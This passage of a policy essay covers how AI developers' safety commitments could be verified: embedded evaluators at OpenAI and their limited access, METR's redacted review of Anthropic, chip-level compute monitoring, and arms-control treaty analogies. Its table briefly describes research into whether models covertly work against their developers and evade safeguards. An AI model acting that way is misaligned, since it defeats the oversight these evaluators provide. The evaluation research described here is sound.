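| **Apollo Research, at OpenAI** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with limits on whom they may talk to |
| **METR, at OpenAI** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A broader study of monitoring still needs an agreement on scope |
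| **Transluce, at OpenAI** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| **Goodfire, at OpenAI** | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For thresholds, this is the biggest gap. Apollo might discover that a model hides its intentions, but nobody in the programme has the job of finding out whether OpenAI crossed a limit it had promised to respect.

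Access to staff is another weak point. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who suspects that managers have quietly moved a threshold is unlikely to raise it in a conversation that the company knows about. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

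OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable answer for a pilot, but Altman had promised "employee-like access". Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, says he asked colleagues why they were negotiating with auditors over small improvements when Altman had already promised more, and that nobody had a good answer.

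Even generous access may leave the public with little to check. When METR reported in November on the pace of Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the key evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The redactions include the analysis of what might slow progress down, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It is unclear whether the new agreement's narrower categories would have kept that analysis in the report.

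The public therefore needs to know how independent METR is. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. Sinha cites a complaint by the investor David Sacks that METR and Anthropic share investors and staff. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, but Sinha points out that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, not the bank. Anthropic can also withdraw the invitation after a bad report, which a bank cannot do.

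Embedded evaluators, though, could check the delay to the training run, which no other outsider can do. METR's earlier visit showed this, because its report revealed three unreleased models and roughly when Anthropic finished training each of them, between July and October, according to The Indian Express. That visit ended on 29 October, before the delayed run was originally due to start. If METR's embedded team can see the training schedule, it could publish the old and new start dates without revealing anything about the model. It could also check from usage records whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait after training a new model, though Tech Trenches notes that the company has not said anyone will.

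### Records kept by the chips

The strongest check would work without the company's cooperation once the equipment was installed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, describes one version. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, which inspectors would use to check that the declared run produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could assemble a large cluster of unrecorded chips.

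With snapshots, inspectors can detect a run too small to notice in a company's total power use. Suppose a developer owns 1.4 million chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 60 random chips, they have about a 99% chance of picking at least one that took part. They could also tell whether three ten-day runs produced three models or one, because a continued run starts with the weights from the end of the previous run.

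A simpler method checks where a chip is by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could expose smuggled chips, but it doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing a separate processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, where it could monitor the chip's work and enforce a limit by stopping it. Rivals would then have to trust the case instead of trusting each other to respect the threshold. The case is difficult to trust when the developer has the chips in its own building and years to experiment on them. The paper describes the system as technically challenging, and the millions of chips already in use do not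 have it. The processor would also measure operations most easily, so it would share the weaknesses of any compute limit.

### What one state can see of another

Governments that distrust each other cannot rely on invited evaluators, at least at first, so they have tended to restrict activities they can observe from a distance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to police an underground ban, and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three.

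Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves is SALT, the arms control talks that began in 1969. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the counting. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides kept adding them.

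A count of AI chips is the nearest equivalent to a count of launchers, because factories make the chips, buyers pay for them, and large clusters need visible buildings and power. A large training run is harder to observe because it resembles other work, but it still needs many chips for days or weeks. A rate of self-improvement has no physical size, and Sinha writes that nobody has built the tool for measuring it that Amodei's speed limit would need. To measure the rate, somebody has to test a company's best models at two dates, compare the progress with an earlier period and work out how much of the difference is due to AI. METR could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only roughly, even with internal data and staff interviews, and a foreign government relying on satellite images would have neither.

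The second SALT treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never ratified, partly solved the warhead problem. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them. An AI treaty could similarly count every large cluster as running at full speed on one forbidden model. This would remove the argument over utilisation but also restrict data centres that only serve customers, unless their owners let inspectors in to confirm that.

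Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, 16 of them need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for exceeding it. But as algorithms improve, such a cluster could train more capable models with the same computing power.

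*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, gives the most detailed plan for checking without revealing company secrets. It describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Each method can be fairly poor if the methods are independent. If each of the six had only an 11% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be just over 50%, enough to sustain the conditional promise in the two-developer example. A state that could defeat two methods with the same trick would be more likely to avoid detection.

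Baker and colleagues say that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested. Their plan is also limited to development and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips. The methods that rely on people need no new hardware, so governments could start with those, provided employees can speak to inspectors without their employer in the room.
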